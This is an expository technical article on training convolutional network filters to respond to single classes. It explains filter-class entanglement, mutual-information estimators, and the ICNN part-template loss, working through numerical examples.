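# Training Convolutional Filters to Match Classes with Mutual Information

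## Filters, classes and mutual information

A convolutional neural network (CNN) recognises images by sliding many small learned pattern detectors, called filters, across them. Engineers usually train one on labelled images, adjusting its weights until it predicts the right class ("cat", "ship") as often as possible. This training doesn't specify what each filter should detect, and in practice one filter usually responds to images of several classes. A line of research that began around 2017 tries to change this during training so that each filter matches one class or a few, in the hope that a person can then look at a filter and know what it stands for. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, here measures how much knowing the strength of a filter's response reduces uncertainty about the class of the image. These methods either try to increase it during training or use it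 to evaluate the result.

### From an image to class probabilities

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers, and a filter is a smaller grid of weights. A convolutional layer places each filter over every position in the image, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this is, strictly speaking, cross-correlation, though the field calls it convolution. The sums, arranged by position, form the filter's activation map, which is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A simple function then usually sets negative values to zero. The next layer takes all the maps as its input, so its filters detect combinations of the patterns found by the previous layer. Pooling steps along the way shrink the maps.

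After the last convolutional layer, the network throws away position. The usual recipe, which *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) sets out step by step for physicists, averages each map over all its positions:

$$h_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u=1}^{H}\sum_{v=1}^{W} F_k(u,v)$$

Here $F_k$ is the map of filter $k$, $H$ and $W$ are its height and width, and $h_k$ is a single number, the filter's activation. A final linear layer gives each class $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

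$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}h_k + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and ship, and an image gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training needs a number that is small when these probabilities are good. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the average over the $N$ training images of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

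$$L_{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The image above adds 0.41 to the sum if it shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. An optimiser then nudges every weight in the network, including those in the filters, in the direction that lowers the loss. Training with this loss alone is called "standard training", and it is the baseline for all the methods that try to tie filters to classes.

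Those methods mostly act on the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to whatever best separates the classes. Early filters respond to edges, blobs and changes of contrast, and intermediate ones to textures and repeated motifs. Reserving an edge detector for cats would be wasteful, since ships have edges too. The last layer is also practical to work with because its activations go straight into the linear layer, so the weight connecting a filter to the cat score can be read directly.

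### Filter-class entanglement

Imagine a filter in that last layer that fires for cats, dogs and ships. No ordinary word covers the three, and a person who sees the filter active learns only that the image probably belongs to one of them. The class "cat", for its part, relies on this filter and on a dozen others, each with its own odd collection of classes. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, call this many-to-many relation filter-class entanglement, and they count it among the most critical obstacles to understanding CNNs. (That is a judgement about what makes networks hard to read. It would take tests with people to establish it.)

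Standard training does not penalize entanglement. The cross-entropy loss depends on the final probabilities, and the filters affect those only through weighted sums. Say filter A fires for cats, dogs and ships, and filter B fires for cats, frogs and trucks. Only a cat activates both, so the linear layer can identify cats by adding A and B, although neither is a cat filter. Codes like this can also use fewer filters than there are classes. Four filters that are each either on or off have sixteen joint settings, more than enough to tell ten classes apart. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a layer of $N$ filters has $2^N$ possible combinations, all of which a person trying to explain the layer would have to consider.

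Entanglement in real networks is a matter of degree. Wang, Morariu and Davis (2016), in *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition*, describe two competing views from earlier work, one that some neurons are "grandmother cells" that fire for a single category, and the other that neurons form a distributed code in which any one neuron's firing means little. The earlier experiments they cite found a mixture of both in an ordinary CNN. A standard network may therefore already contain some class-specific filters, so a training method has to be judged by how many more it produces.

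### Entropy and mutual information

Judging that requires a measure. The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once somebody knows the value of another variable $X$:

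$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y \mid X = x)$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two, and it comes out the same whichever variable one starts from:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it cannot exceed the smaller of the two variables' entropies. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses it to measure how well clusters found in a network's internal representations match 47 human categories of texture.

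Now take 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and ask of each image only whether it shows a cat. One image in ten does, so the entropy of the answer is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.469 \text{ bits.}$$

A filter that fires for every cat and nothing else removes all that uncertainty. Its mutual information with the question is 0.469 bits (0.325 nats), the most any filter can reach here.

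The filter for cats, dogs and ships fires on 300 images, or 30% of the total. When it doesn't fire, the image is certainly not a cat. When it fires, the chance of a cat is one in three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The conditional entropy is therefore $0.3 \times 0.918 = 0.275$ bits, and the mutual information is $0.469 - 0.275 = 0.194$ bits (0.134 nats), less than half of the 0.469 bits for a filter that fires only for cats.

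Mutual information is harder to calculate for real filters, because activations are continuous and the probabilities must be estimated from a finite sample of images. Small samples bias the estimate even when both variables are categorical, and the texture study corrects for this bias.

### Why inspecting a finished network does not help

Most work on understanding filters examines a network after it has been trained, an approach known as post-hoc interpretation. One method collects the images that make a filter respond most strongly. Another, Grad-CAM, weights each filter's activation map by its contribution to a chosen class and combines the maps into a heat map over the image. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they work on existing networks.

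These methods don't change the network's weights. Someone who looks at the twenty images that excite the cat-dog-ship filter most might see only cats and label it a "cat filter", but it will still fire for dogs and ships. A more careful inspector would correctly list all three classes, but the filter would still be entangled. Liang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both give this as their reason for intervening during training. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, argue more generally that post-hoc explanations often fail to capture faithfully how the network computes its answer. They contrast these explanations with "self-interpretable" networks, whose structure provides an explanation along with the prediction.

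### Assigning filters to classes in advance

The simplest way to get class-specific filters is to assign each filter to a class before training. Several groups did this in the 2010s, mainly to improve accuracy.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Discriminative Features via Label Consistent Neural Network*, worried that the training signal fades on its way back from the output to the earlier layers. Their remedy was to give a late hidden layer a target of its own. In their worked example the layer has seven neurons: the first two belong to class 1, the next three to class 2 and the last two to class 3. For an image of class 2, the ideal response is therefore $q = (0,0,1,1,1,0,0)$. The training loss becomes

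$$L = L_{CE} + \alpha\,\lVert q - A x\rVert^2$$

where $x$ holds the layer's actual activations, $A$ is a learned square matrix and $\alpha$ is a small weight, 0.0375 in their experiments on CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes). The matrix matters more than it seems to. The target applies to $Ax$, a set of mixtures of the neurons, so the neurons themselves can stay fairly entangled as long as $A$ can sort them out. Jiang and colleagues were content with that, and note that classes may still share features.

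On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the error fell from 10.41% to 9.75%. A competing method that supervised every hidden layer reached 9.78%, which Jiang and colleagues took as a hint that the late layers are the right place to intervene. The two methods differ by only three of the 10,000 test images, so the result hints at little more than that supervising one late layer may be enough. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the share of images whose correct class was the network's first guess rose from 62.64% to 68.68%. This large gain is measured against a weak baseline, the group's own run of a network called GoogLeNet, which fell well short of that network's published results. When any of the first five guesses could be correct, the baseline scored 85.54% and the new method 89.03%, still below the 89.93% published for GoogLeNet.

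Wang and colleagues tied filters to classes more directly. For fine-grained recognition, such as telling apart similar bird species or car models, they added ten new filters for each class. The network takes each filter's strongest response anywhere in the image and averages these over a class's ten filters to get that class's score in an extra cross-entropy loss. There are no learned weights between the filters and this loss, so no matrix can separate classes that the filters mix together. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, this supervision raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.8%. The filters had to be initialized from clusters of image patches from their own class, because that part of the network failed to converge from a random start.

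Martinez, Modolo and colleagues (2019), in *Action recognition with spatial-temporal discriminative filter banks*, applied the design to video, with five filters for each of 400 human actions. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.9% with a network that processes single frames. They also added a layer that lets every class use the filters of all the others. This makes sense for accuracy, since "eating a burger" and "eating a hot-dog" have much in common, but it means that each filter no longer counts for only one class.

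Liang and colleagues describe these methods as attempts to raise accuracy under a rigid scheme that assigns each filter to one class and gives every class the same number of filters. This is roughly fair, although Jiang and colleagues gave their leftover neurons to the classes whose images vary most, and accuracy was not the only benefit claimed. Wang and colleagues already listed "high human interpretability" among the merits of their filter bank. One of their examples was a filter assigned to the Tesla Model S that detects the car's distinctive tail. They also showed a failure, in which a filter assigned to one car model detected licence plates, which nearly all cars have.

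Fixed assignment is still in use. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) gives every neuron or filter in every learned layer a permanent class, this time to train without backpropagation, the usual way of passing the error back through the layers. Interpretability researchers object that nobody knows beforehand how many filters a class needs or which classes should share them. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed plan therefore lowers performance.

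Three later methods make interpretability the main goal and leave more of the matching to training. The interpretable CNN (ICNN) of Zhang, Wu and Zhu adds a loss equal to the negative mutual information between a filter's activation maps and a set of part templates, which pushes each filter towards a single object part. The Class-Specific Gate (CSG) of Liang and colleagues learns a sparse matrix that determines which filters can pass on their activations for each class. PICNN, by Guo and colleagues, uses learned probabilities to sample a cluster of filters for each class and trains the classifier to use only that cluster. The CSG and PICNN papers both report the mutual information score (MIS), which is the highest mutual information between each filter and any one class, averaged over the filters in the layer.

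## Which mutual information should be maximised

"Mutual information between filters and classes" can refer to three different quantities, and raising one of them doesn't necessarily raise the others. Write $h = (h_1, \dots, h_K)$ for the activations of all $K$ filters in a layer, $Y$ for the class of the image, and $Y_c$ for the answer to the yes-or-no question whether the image belongs to class $c$. Layer information, $I(h;Y)$, is what all the filters together reveal about the class. Label information, $I(h_k;Y)$, is what one filter reveals about the class. One-versus-rest information, $I(h_k;Y_c)$, is what one filter reveals about whether the image shows, say, a cat. Since $h_k$ is part of $h$, and $Y$ determines $Y_c$, the three always stand in the same order:

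$$I(h_k;Y_c) \le I(h_k;Y) \le I(h;Y) \le H(Y)$$

A layer can carry much more label information than its neurons do individually. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) describes two on-off neurons and two classes, where an image belongs to class 1 when exactly one of the neurons fires. Each neuron alone can be independent of the class, and so carry no label information, although the pair identifies the class perfectly. The paper also reports experiments with fully connected networks, in which every neuron reads the whole previous layer, trained on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Neurons in the second hidden layer individually carried more label information than neurons in the first. The second layer as a whole cannot have carried more than the first, because it is computed entirely from the first. Instead, the same information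 had become easier to find in single neurons, and more neurons duplicated each other.

### What cross-entropy already does

Standard training already pushes layer information up. Let $p(y \mid h)$ be the true probability of class $y$ given the activations, and $q(y \mid h)$ the probability that the network predicts. For a given $h$, the expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid h)\log q(y \mid h) = -\sum_y p(y \mid h)\log p(y \mid h) + \sum_y p(y \mid h)\log\frac{p(y \mid h)}{q(y \mid h)}$$

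The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. Averaging over $h$ turns the other sum on the right into the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid h)$, so $L_{CE} \ge H(Y \mid h)$. Substituting this into the definition $I(h;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h)$ gives

$$I(h;Y) \ge H(Y) - L_{CE}$$

With ten equally frequent classes, $H(Y)$ is 2.303 nats. If the cross-entropy is 0.3 nats, the layer carries at least 2.0 nats about the class. (A network that has memorised its training images can reach almost zero cross-entropy on them, so the figure means something about new images only if the loss comes from new images.)

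This bound appears in several fields. *Semantic Communication with Memory* (2023) derives it to justify training a communication system with cross-entropy. Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, conclude that neural network classifiers are mutual information estimators. Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, go further and call minimising cross-entropy equivalent to maximising the information between features and labels. The inequality alone supports only their weaker term, "proxy", because better predicted probabilities can lower the loss without any change in the features.

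Optimising the loss or the layer information does not disentangle filters, because neither quantity distinguishes pure filters from reversible mixtures of them. Suppose one filter fires only for cats, with strength $h_1$, and another only for dogs, with strength $h_2$. Replace them with the mixtures $g_1 = 2h_1 + h_2$ and $g_2 = h_1 + 2h_2$. Both new filters fire for cats and dogs, but the final linear layer can recover the old activations exactly, since $h_1 = (2g_1 - g_2)/3$ and $h_2 = (2g_2 - g_1)/3$. With its weights adjusted accordingly, every image gets the same scores and the same loss as before. The layer information is also the same, because mutual information is "reparameterization-invariant" (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*), meaning that a reversible change of variables does not change it.

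*DUNE* (2026) uses the same freedom in the opposite direction, on trained networks. It collects the places in images that activate a mixed unit most strongly and clusters them by what the previous layer contributed. It then replaces the unit with one new unit per cluster, choosing weights so that the new activations add up exactly to the old one. This changes what single units contain but not the function the network computes, so the cross-entropy stays the same.

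### One filter, four classes

An example with four equally frequent classes shows the problem with maximising label information, which might seem the natural choice because it concerns one filter at a time. The label has an entropy of 2 bits, and the yes-or-no question of whether an image belongs to a given class has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If an on-off filter responds in the same way to every image of a class, the class determines its activation, so $H(h_k \mid Y)$ is zero and the label information equals the filter's entropy, $H(h_k)$.

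A filter that fires for two of the four classes is on half the time, so it carries 1 bit about the label. But it carries little information about whether an input belongs to a given one of those two classes. When the filter is on, the chance is one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and when it is off, no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the one-versus-rest information is $0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits. A filter that fires for one class is on a quarter of the time and carries 0.811 bits about the label and the same 0.811 bits about its class.

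| The filter fires for | Label information | Highest one-versus-rest information |
|---|---|---|
| one class | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| two classes | 1 bit | 0.311 bits |
| three classes | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits, about the class that leaves it off |

Maximising label information would therefore prefer the entangled filter. The preference grows with the number of classes. An on-off filter that fires for $m$ of $C$ equally frequent classes carries

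$$I(h_k;Y) = -\frac{m}{C}\log_2\frac{m}{C} - \left(1-\frac{m}{C}\right)\log_2\left(1-\frac{m}{C}\right)$$

which peaks at 1 bit when $m$ is half of $C$. With ten classes, a filter for one class carries 0.469 bits. With 1,000 classes it carries 0.011 bits, against 1 bit for a filter that fires for any 500 of them.

Amjad and colleagues noticed that a neuron useful for a single class can have low label information when classes are many. They proposed a different score, KL selectivity, which takes the largest KL divergence between a neuron's outputs for one class and its outputs overall:

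$$\max_y D_{KL}\big(P(h_k \mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(h_k)\big)$$

In the four-class example, this divergence is 2 bits for the one-class filter and 1 bit for the two-class filter, so the more specialised filter scores higher, as one would want. Label information averages the same divergences over all classes, which hides the one-class filter's specialisation.

One-versus-rest information also ranks the filters correctly here, but it can give high scores to filters that are not specific to one class. In the table's last row, a filter that fires for everything except ships scores as well as a ship filter. KL selectivity has the same problem. A filter with graded activations can also score highly. If it responds with strength 1 to cats, 2 to dogs, 3 to frogs and 4 to ships, it reveals the class completely, so it has the full 0.811 bits about each of the four classes without being specific to any of them.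 A high value is good evidence of a one-class filter only when the filter is roughly on-off and fires for the class in question.

A high average over filters also doesn't guarantee that every class has a filter. Amjad and colleagues point out that all the neurons in a layer may be most selective for the same class if that class is especially easy to recognise. A layer of 64 perfect ship filters would get the maximum score for one-versus-rest information but couldn't tell a cat from a dog. Any such term has to be combined with cross-entropy, which penalises the layer for the classes it leaves out.

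### How many filters a one-class code needs

With only two filters, the layer in the four-class network can still carry the full 2 bits. If filter A fires for classes 1 and 2, and filter B for classes 1 and 3, their four joint settings identify all four classes. If A fires only for class 1 and B only for class 2, both filters are off for classes 3 and 4, and the layer's information drops to 1.5 bits. By the bound above, cross-entropy then cannot fall below 0.5 bits (0.347 nats), and the best possible accuracy is 75%. Adding a third filter that fires only for class 3 restores the full 2 bits, because class 4 is then the only class for which no filter fires.

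$K$ on-off filters have $2^K$ joint settings, so a shared code for $C$ classes needs only $\log_2 C$ filters, rounded up, while a strict one-class code needs about $C$. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that means 10 filters instead of roughly 1,000. Graded activations further reduce the number of filters the shared code needs.

In a small experiment, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, trained eight on-off neurons that together came close to the limit of $K$ bits for $K$ on-off units. Each image could contain up to eight horizontal bars, each present with probability 1/2, which makes 256 possible images and 8 bits of entropy. The training used no labels and pushed each neuron to encode something about the image that the others didn't. Almost every neuron came to encode a different bar, so a person could read the code easily even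 though no neuron stood for any one of the 256 images.

How much this matters depends on the size of the layer. Liang and colleagues' networks had 64 filters in the last convolutional layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for a task with six animals, so both had ample room for one-class filters. Their ImageNet network had 512 filters for 1,000 classes, so the classes had to share filters. Wide layers can also have many more neurons than they need. In one of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, 100 of the 500 neurons in the last hidden layer were enough for full accuracy. Limited capacity rules out strict one-class codes only when classes outnumber filters, but it favours sharing filters among classes in standard training well before that point.

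### Making the information trainable

Training requires an estimate of mutual information that changes smoothly with the weights. A simple way to estimate mutual information is to sort activations into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each class. Amjad and colleagues used only two bins, on and off, and found that finer bins made little difference to their conclusions. Binning works for measuring a finished network but not for training one, because a tiny change in a weight rarely moves an activation across the edge of a bin, so the counts stay the same and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

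One solution is to repeat the cross-entropy argument for a single filter. Give filter $k$ a small classifier $q$ that sees only $h_k$ and predicts whether the image belongs to class $c$. Then

$$I(h_k;Y_c) \ge H(Y_c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y_c \mid h_k)\big]$$

The last term is minus the small classifier's cross-entropy. Barber and Agakov published this kind of bound in 2003, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives it in this form, with an arbitrary $q$. In the example with ten classes, if a small classifier had a loss of 0.2 bits, its filter would carry at least 0.269 of the possible 0.469 bits. Poole and colleagues note that an unknown entropy often makes such bounds impossible to evaluate, but here the entropy can be computed by counting the images in each class.

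The bound is only as good as the small classifier, and logistic regression on one activation can only rise or fall with $h_k$, so it would miss a filter whose activation is medium for cats and low or high for other classes. This restriction may be an advantage for interpretability. Requiring the predicted probability to rise with $h_k$ would also exclude filters that indicate a class by staying inactive. The method involves more bookkeeping, because it needs one classifier for every pair of filter and class, which makes 640 for the CIFAR-10 network and 512,000 for the ImageNet one. It also needs a rule for assigning a target class to each filter. The filter bank of Wang, Morariu and Davis is similar to this design, but it fixes the classes in advance and scores ten filters together.

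Neural estimators replace the small classifier with a "critic", a network $T$ that learns to give high scores to true pairs of activation and label and low scores to randomly shuffled pairs. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound:

$$I(h_k;Y_c) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(h_k,\,y)}\big[T(h_k,y)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(h_k)\,p(y)}\big[e^{T(h_k,y)}\big]$$

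Poole and colleagues showed that the number MINE produces in practice is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. MINE subtracts the logarithm of an average, which is biased low when the average is taken over a finite batch of images, so the estimate is biased high. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) explains that InfoNCE, a related estimator, moves the logarithm inside the average. This gives a valid lower bound with less noise, but the bound can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

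Poole and colleagues found that such estimators suffer from high bias or high variance when the mutual information is large. It is always small for one filter and a yes-or-no question, because the answer contains at most 1 bit, while InfoNCE can measure up to 7 bits with a batch of 128 images. Rare classes are more likely to cause difficulty in practice, since with 1,000 classes most batches of 128 contain no image of a given class. When the entropy of the label is already known, a critic has little advantage over a small classifier. These estimators are more useful when both variables are complicated, such as two views of an image.

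Dependence measures avoid both classifiers and critics. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) takes a batch of $n$ images and builds two tables of similarities. Entry $(i,j)$ of table $A$ gives how alike the activations of images $i$ and $j$ are, and the same entry of table $B$ gives how alike their labels are. HSIC measures how well the tables agree after centring:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(A J B J)$$

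where $J$ subtracts the averages. It is smooth in the activations and needs no extra training. But it is not mutual information and has no unit such as bits, and its value depends on how quickly similarity is set to fall with distance. If it falls too slowly, all images look alike. If it falls too fast, every image resembles only itself.

### Adding information between labels and predictions

A recent experiment puts a measure of this last type into the training of CNNs. Zaugg, Ingold and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Regularization with Mutual Information in Training CNNs*, start with cross-entropy and gradually shift the weight to the information between the true label $Y$ and the network's prediction $\hat{Y}$:

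$$L = f(t)\,L_{CE} - \big(1-f(t)\big)\,I(Y;\hat{Y}), \qquad f(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t}}$$

Here $t$ counts the passes through the training images, starting at zero. Cross-entropy has all the weight at first, half at $t = 3$ and about a tenth after 100 passes. Training has to start with cross-entropy, which Zaugg and colleagues call an "ignitor", because the gradient of the information term vanishes in an untrained network.

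To calculate the information, they fill a table with the similarities of every pair of predictions in a batch, $K_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2/s^2)$, and scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The scaled table $A$ has an entropy of its own:

$$H_\alpha(A) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \mathrm{tr}(A^\alpha), \qquad \alpha = 1.01$$

This is zero if all the predictions are identical, and $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, if they form ten tight, equally large and well separated clusters. A second table does the same for the labels. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and rescaling gives a joint entropy, and the mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint one. Zaugg and colleagues tried 100 values of the width $s$, looking for the one that made the table of predictions most similar to the table of labels. The best width changes as the network learns, so they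 could compare values consistently only during a limited period early in training.

Zaugg and colleagues trained two networks on subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar benchmark of clothing), with 5,000 training images from each. One network had about 44,000 parameters and trained for 50 passes. The other, a standard ResNet-18, had about 200 times as many parameters and trained for 100 passes. Minimising cross-entropy alone raised $I(Y;\hat{Y})$, as theory predicts, and minimising the mixed loss lowered cross-entropy. With ResNet-18 on MNIST, a persistent gap between training and test loss almost closed under the mixed loss. They suggest that the mutual information term could reduce overfitting. They report loss and information curves but no accuracies, so it is unclear whether the mixed loss helped either network classify new images.

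The term cannot act on single filters because it depends only on the final predictions. The mixed filters $g_1$ and $g_2$ from the earlier example give the same predictions as the pure ones, and hence the same $I(Y;\hat{Y})$. Zaugg and colleagues acknowledge that maximising it "ignores the quality of the representations in the layers". Unlike cross-entropy, the term also doesn't penalise swapped labels. If a network called every cat a dog and every dog a cat, neither the distances between predictions nor the information would change, so the remaining cross-entropy is needed to match each output to the right class.

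Other information terms also describe a layer or the output as a whole, so a layer can satisfy them with entangled filters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum mutual information regularized classification*, added the information between label and response to the training of a linear classifier. *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers* (2022) trains ResNet-18 and five other networks with an information loss on the whole classifier. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024) rewards information between a batch of features and the weights of the corresponding classes. *FedCova* (2026) maximises the information between features and labels when some labels are wrong.

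### Training single units on label information

Direct objectives for single units exist in fully connected networks. Makkeh and colleagues trained ten on-off neurons to recognise MNIST digits, giving each neuron the whole image and one yes-or-no part of the label ("is it a 3?"). Their method splits the information in a neuron's output by source. The main goal was to maximise the redundant part, which is available from either the image or the label alone. A successfully trained neuron fires when the image shows its digit, so this goal is close to maximising one-versus-rest information with classes assigned in advance. Small rewards for other parts of the information kept neurons from always giving the same output.

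The entropy of the neurons' outputs fell towards 0.47 bits, the value a perfect detector for one class in ten should have. Average test accuracy over 100 runs was 89.7%, close to the 91.9% of logistic regression. That is an upper limit because the neurons reduce to logistic regression when the label is absent.

Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What should a neuron aim for?*, extended the method to a hidden layer, where nobody has decided which neuron should take which class. If every neuron gets the whole label and ignores the others, they argue, the neurons will inevitably encode much of the same information. They therefore let each neuron see the outputs of its neighbours, and rewarded information that the image and the label share and that the neighbours don't already provide. With 100 hidden neurons this simple goal reached 92.8% on MNIST, and a search over combinations of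 goals raised that to 94.9%. With 2,000 neurons the tuned version reached 97.5%, against 98.0% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 100 neurons reached 42.5%, against 42.2%. (Both figures are low because a small fully connected network is a poor tool for photographs.)

This solves the problem of duplication, but it doesn't require neurons to be class-specific. The goal measures information about the whole label, and an on-off neuron can provide more of that by splitting the classes in half than by picking one out. Schneider and colleagues say that their kind of interpretability describes, in abstract terms, what sort of information processing a neuron does, while other approaches examine how a network solves a specific task.

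A cruder way to act on single units is to add their class selectivity to the loss, without using information theory. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) defines the loss as cross-entropy minus $\alpha$ times the average class selectivity of the network's units. This index measures how far a unit's response to the class that activates it most exceeds its response to the rest. It is recomputed for each batch, and for a convolutional filter it uses the activation averaged over the map. A positive $\alpha$ promotes one-class units, and a negative $\alpha$ discourages them. The term changes selectivity as intended, but *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) found that promoting selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight tested.

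The main methods for convolutional filters reach the goal indirectly. Liang et al. and Guo et al. train their gates and clusters with cross-entropy, and calculate one-versus-rest information only afterwards, as a test. Low cross-entropy with the other filters switched off doesn't prove that the remaining ones are informative, because the true label determines which filters stay on and can leak into the prediction through that selection. The ICNN's part-template loss, from *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), does contain mutual information for each filter, but the class affects it through the choice of template.

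## The mutual-information loss based on part templates

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the ICNN, in which each filter should respond to one part of one class of object, such as a cat's head, rather than to the class as a whole. The filter should activate at a single place in the image and stay inactive for every other class. The network trains on class labels, without part annotations.

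### The templates

Let $x$ be the activation map of one filter, an $n \times n$ grid with its negative values already set to zero. If the filter detects cat heads, the map of a cat photo should have one peak, wherever the head happens to be. Zhang, Wu and Zhu describe this ideal with $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position $\mu$ that the part could occupy. A template is a grid of the same size as the map, with the entries

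$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{d_{ij}}{n},\; -1\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from position $(i,j)$ to $\mu$, $\beta$ determines how quickly the entries fall with distance, and $\tau$ sets their size. A single negative template, with $-\tau$ in every position, describes the ideal map for images of all other classes. The paper uses $\beta = 4$ and $\tau = 0.5/n^2$.

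On a 3×3 map, $\tau$ is $0.5/9 = 0.056$, and the template for a part in the centre is

$$T_{\text{centre}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.056 & -0.019 & -0.056 \\ -0.019 & 0.056 & -0.019 \\ -0.056 & -0.019 & -0.056 \end{pmatrix}$$

One step from the peak, the formula gives $0.056 \times (1 - 4/3) = -0.019$. Two steps away the bracket would be $1 - 8/3 = -1.67$, which the maximum cuts off at $-1$, so the entry is $-0.056$. Larger maps leave more room around the peak. On a 14×14 map the entries stay positive up to three steps away, which makes a diamond of 25 of the 196 positions, and reach their lowest value at seven steps. (The diamond shape comes from counting steps, which is faster to compute than straight-line distance. Round templates would also work.)

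The score for how well a map $x$ fits a template $T$ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, written in the paper as $\mathrm{tr}(x \cdot T)$. Suppose a cat's head gives an activation of 18 in the centre of the 3×3 map and zero elsewhere. The map scores 1 with the centre template, $-1/3$ with the templates for the four neighbouring positions, and $-1$ with the four corner templates and the negative template. If the filter also gives an activation of 18 in a corner, the score with the centre template drops to 0. The negative entries are there to penalise such second peaks, because Zhang, Wu and Zhu assume that a shape repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part.

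The templates have another use while the network processes an image. The network finds the filter's strongest activation, takes the positive template for that position as a mask, and passes on only

$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max(x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\, 0)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $\hat\mu$ is the position of the peak. In the 3×3 example only the peak survives. On a 14×14 map, up to 25 positions do. The network treats images of all classes this way, since it doesn't know the label of a new image, and it never uses the negative template as a mask. If a dog excites the cat-head filter, the strongest part of that response still reaches the next layer. Only training can make the filter ignore dogs.

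### From templates to mutual information

The filter loss treats the template as a random variable with a fixed prior probability of $\alpha/n^2$ for each positive template and $1-\alpha$ for the negative one. The paper sets $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$, so all $n^2+1$ templates have the same prior, $1/(n^2+1)$, which is 0.1 for a 3×3 map. These priors don't account for how common the classes are. With six equally frequent classes, five images in six should match the negative template, but on a 14×14 map its prior is 1 in 197.

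The likelihood of a map given a template is a softmax over the training images:

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{\exp[\mathrm{tr}(x \cdot T)]}{Z_T}, \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x'} \exp[\mathrm{tr}(x' \cdot T)]$$

The sum in $Z_T$ runs over the filter's maps for all training images, so each template divides a total probability of 1 among the images according to how well they fit it. Averaging over the templates gives $p(x) = \sum_T p(T)\,p(x \mid T)$, and the loss for filter $f$ is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

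$$\text{Loss}_f = -I(X;T) = -\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x \mid T)\log\frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose nine of ten training images show cats, each with its head in a different one of the nine positions, where the filter's activation is 18. The tenth shows a ship and does not activate the filter. Its feature map scores 0 with every template, but it matches the negative template best because $Z_T$ is smallest for that template. Each cat scores $-1$ under the negative template, so the ship's probability is $1/(1 + 9e^{-1}) = 0.23$. Under the positive templates, it is only 0.12 to 0.14.

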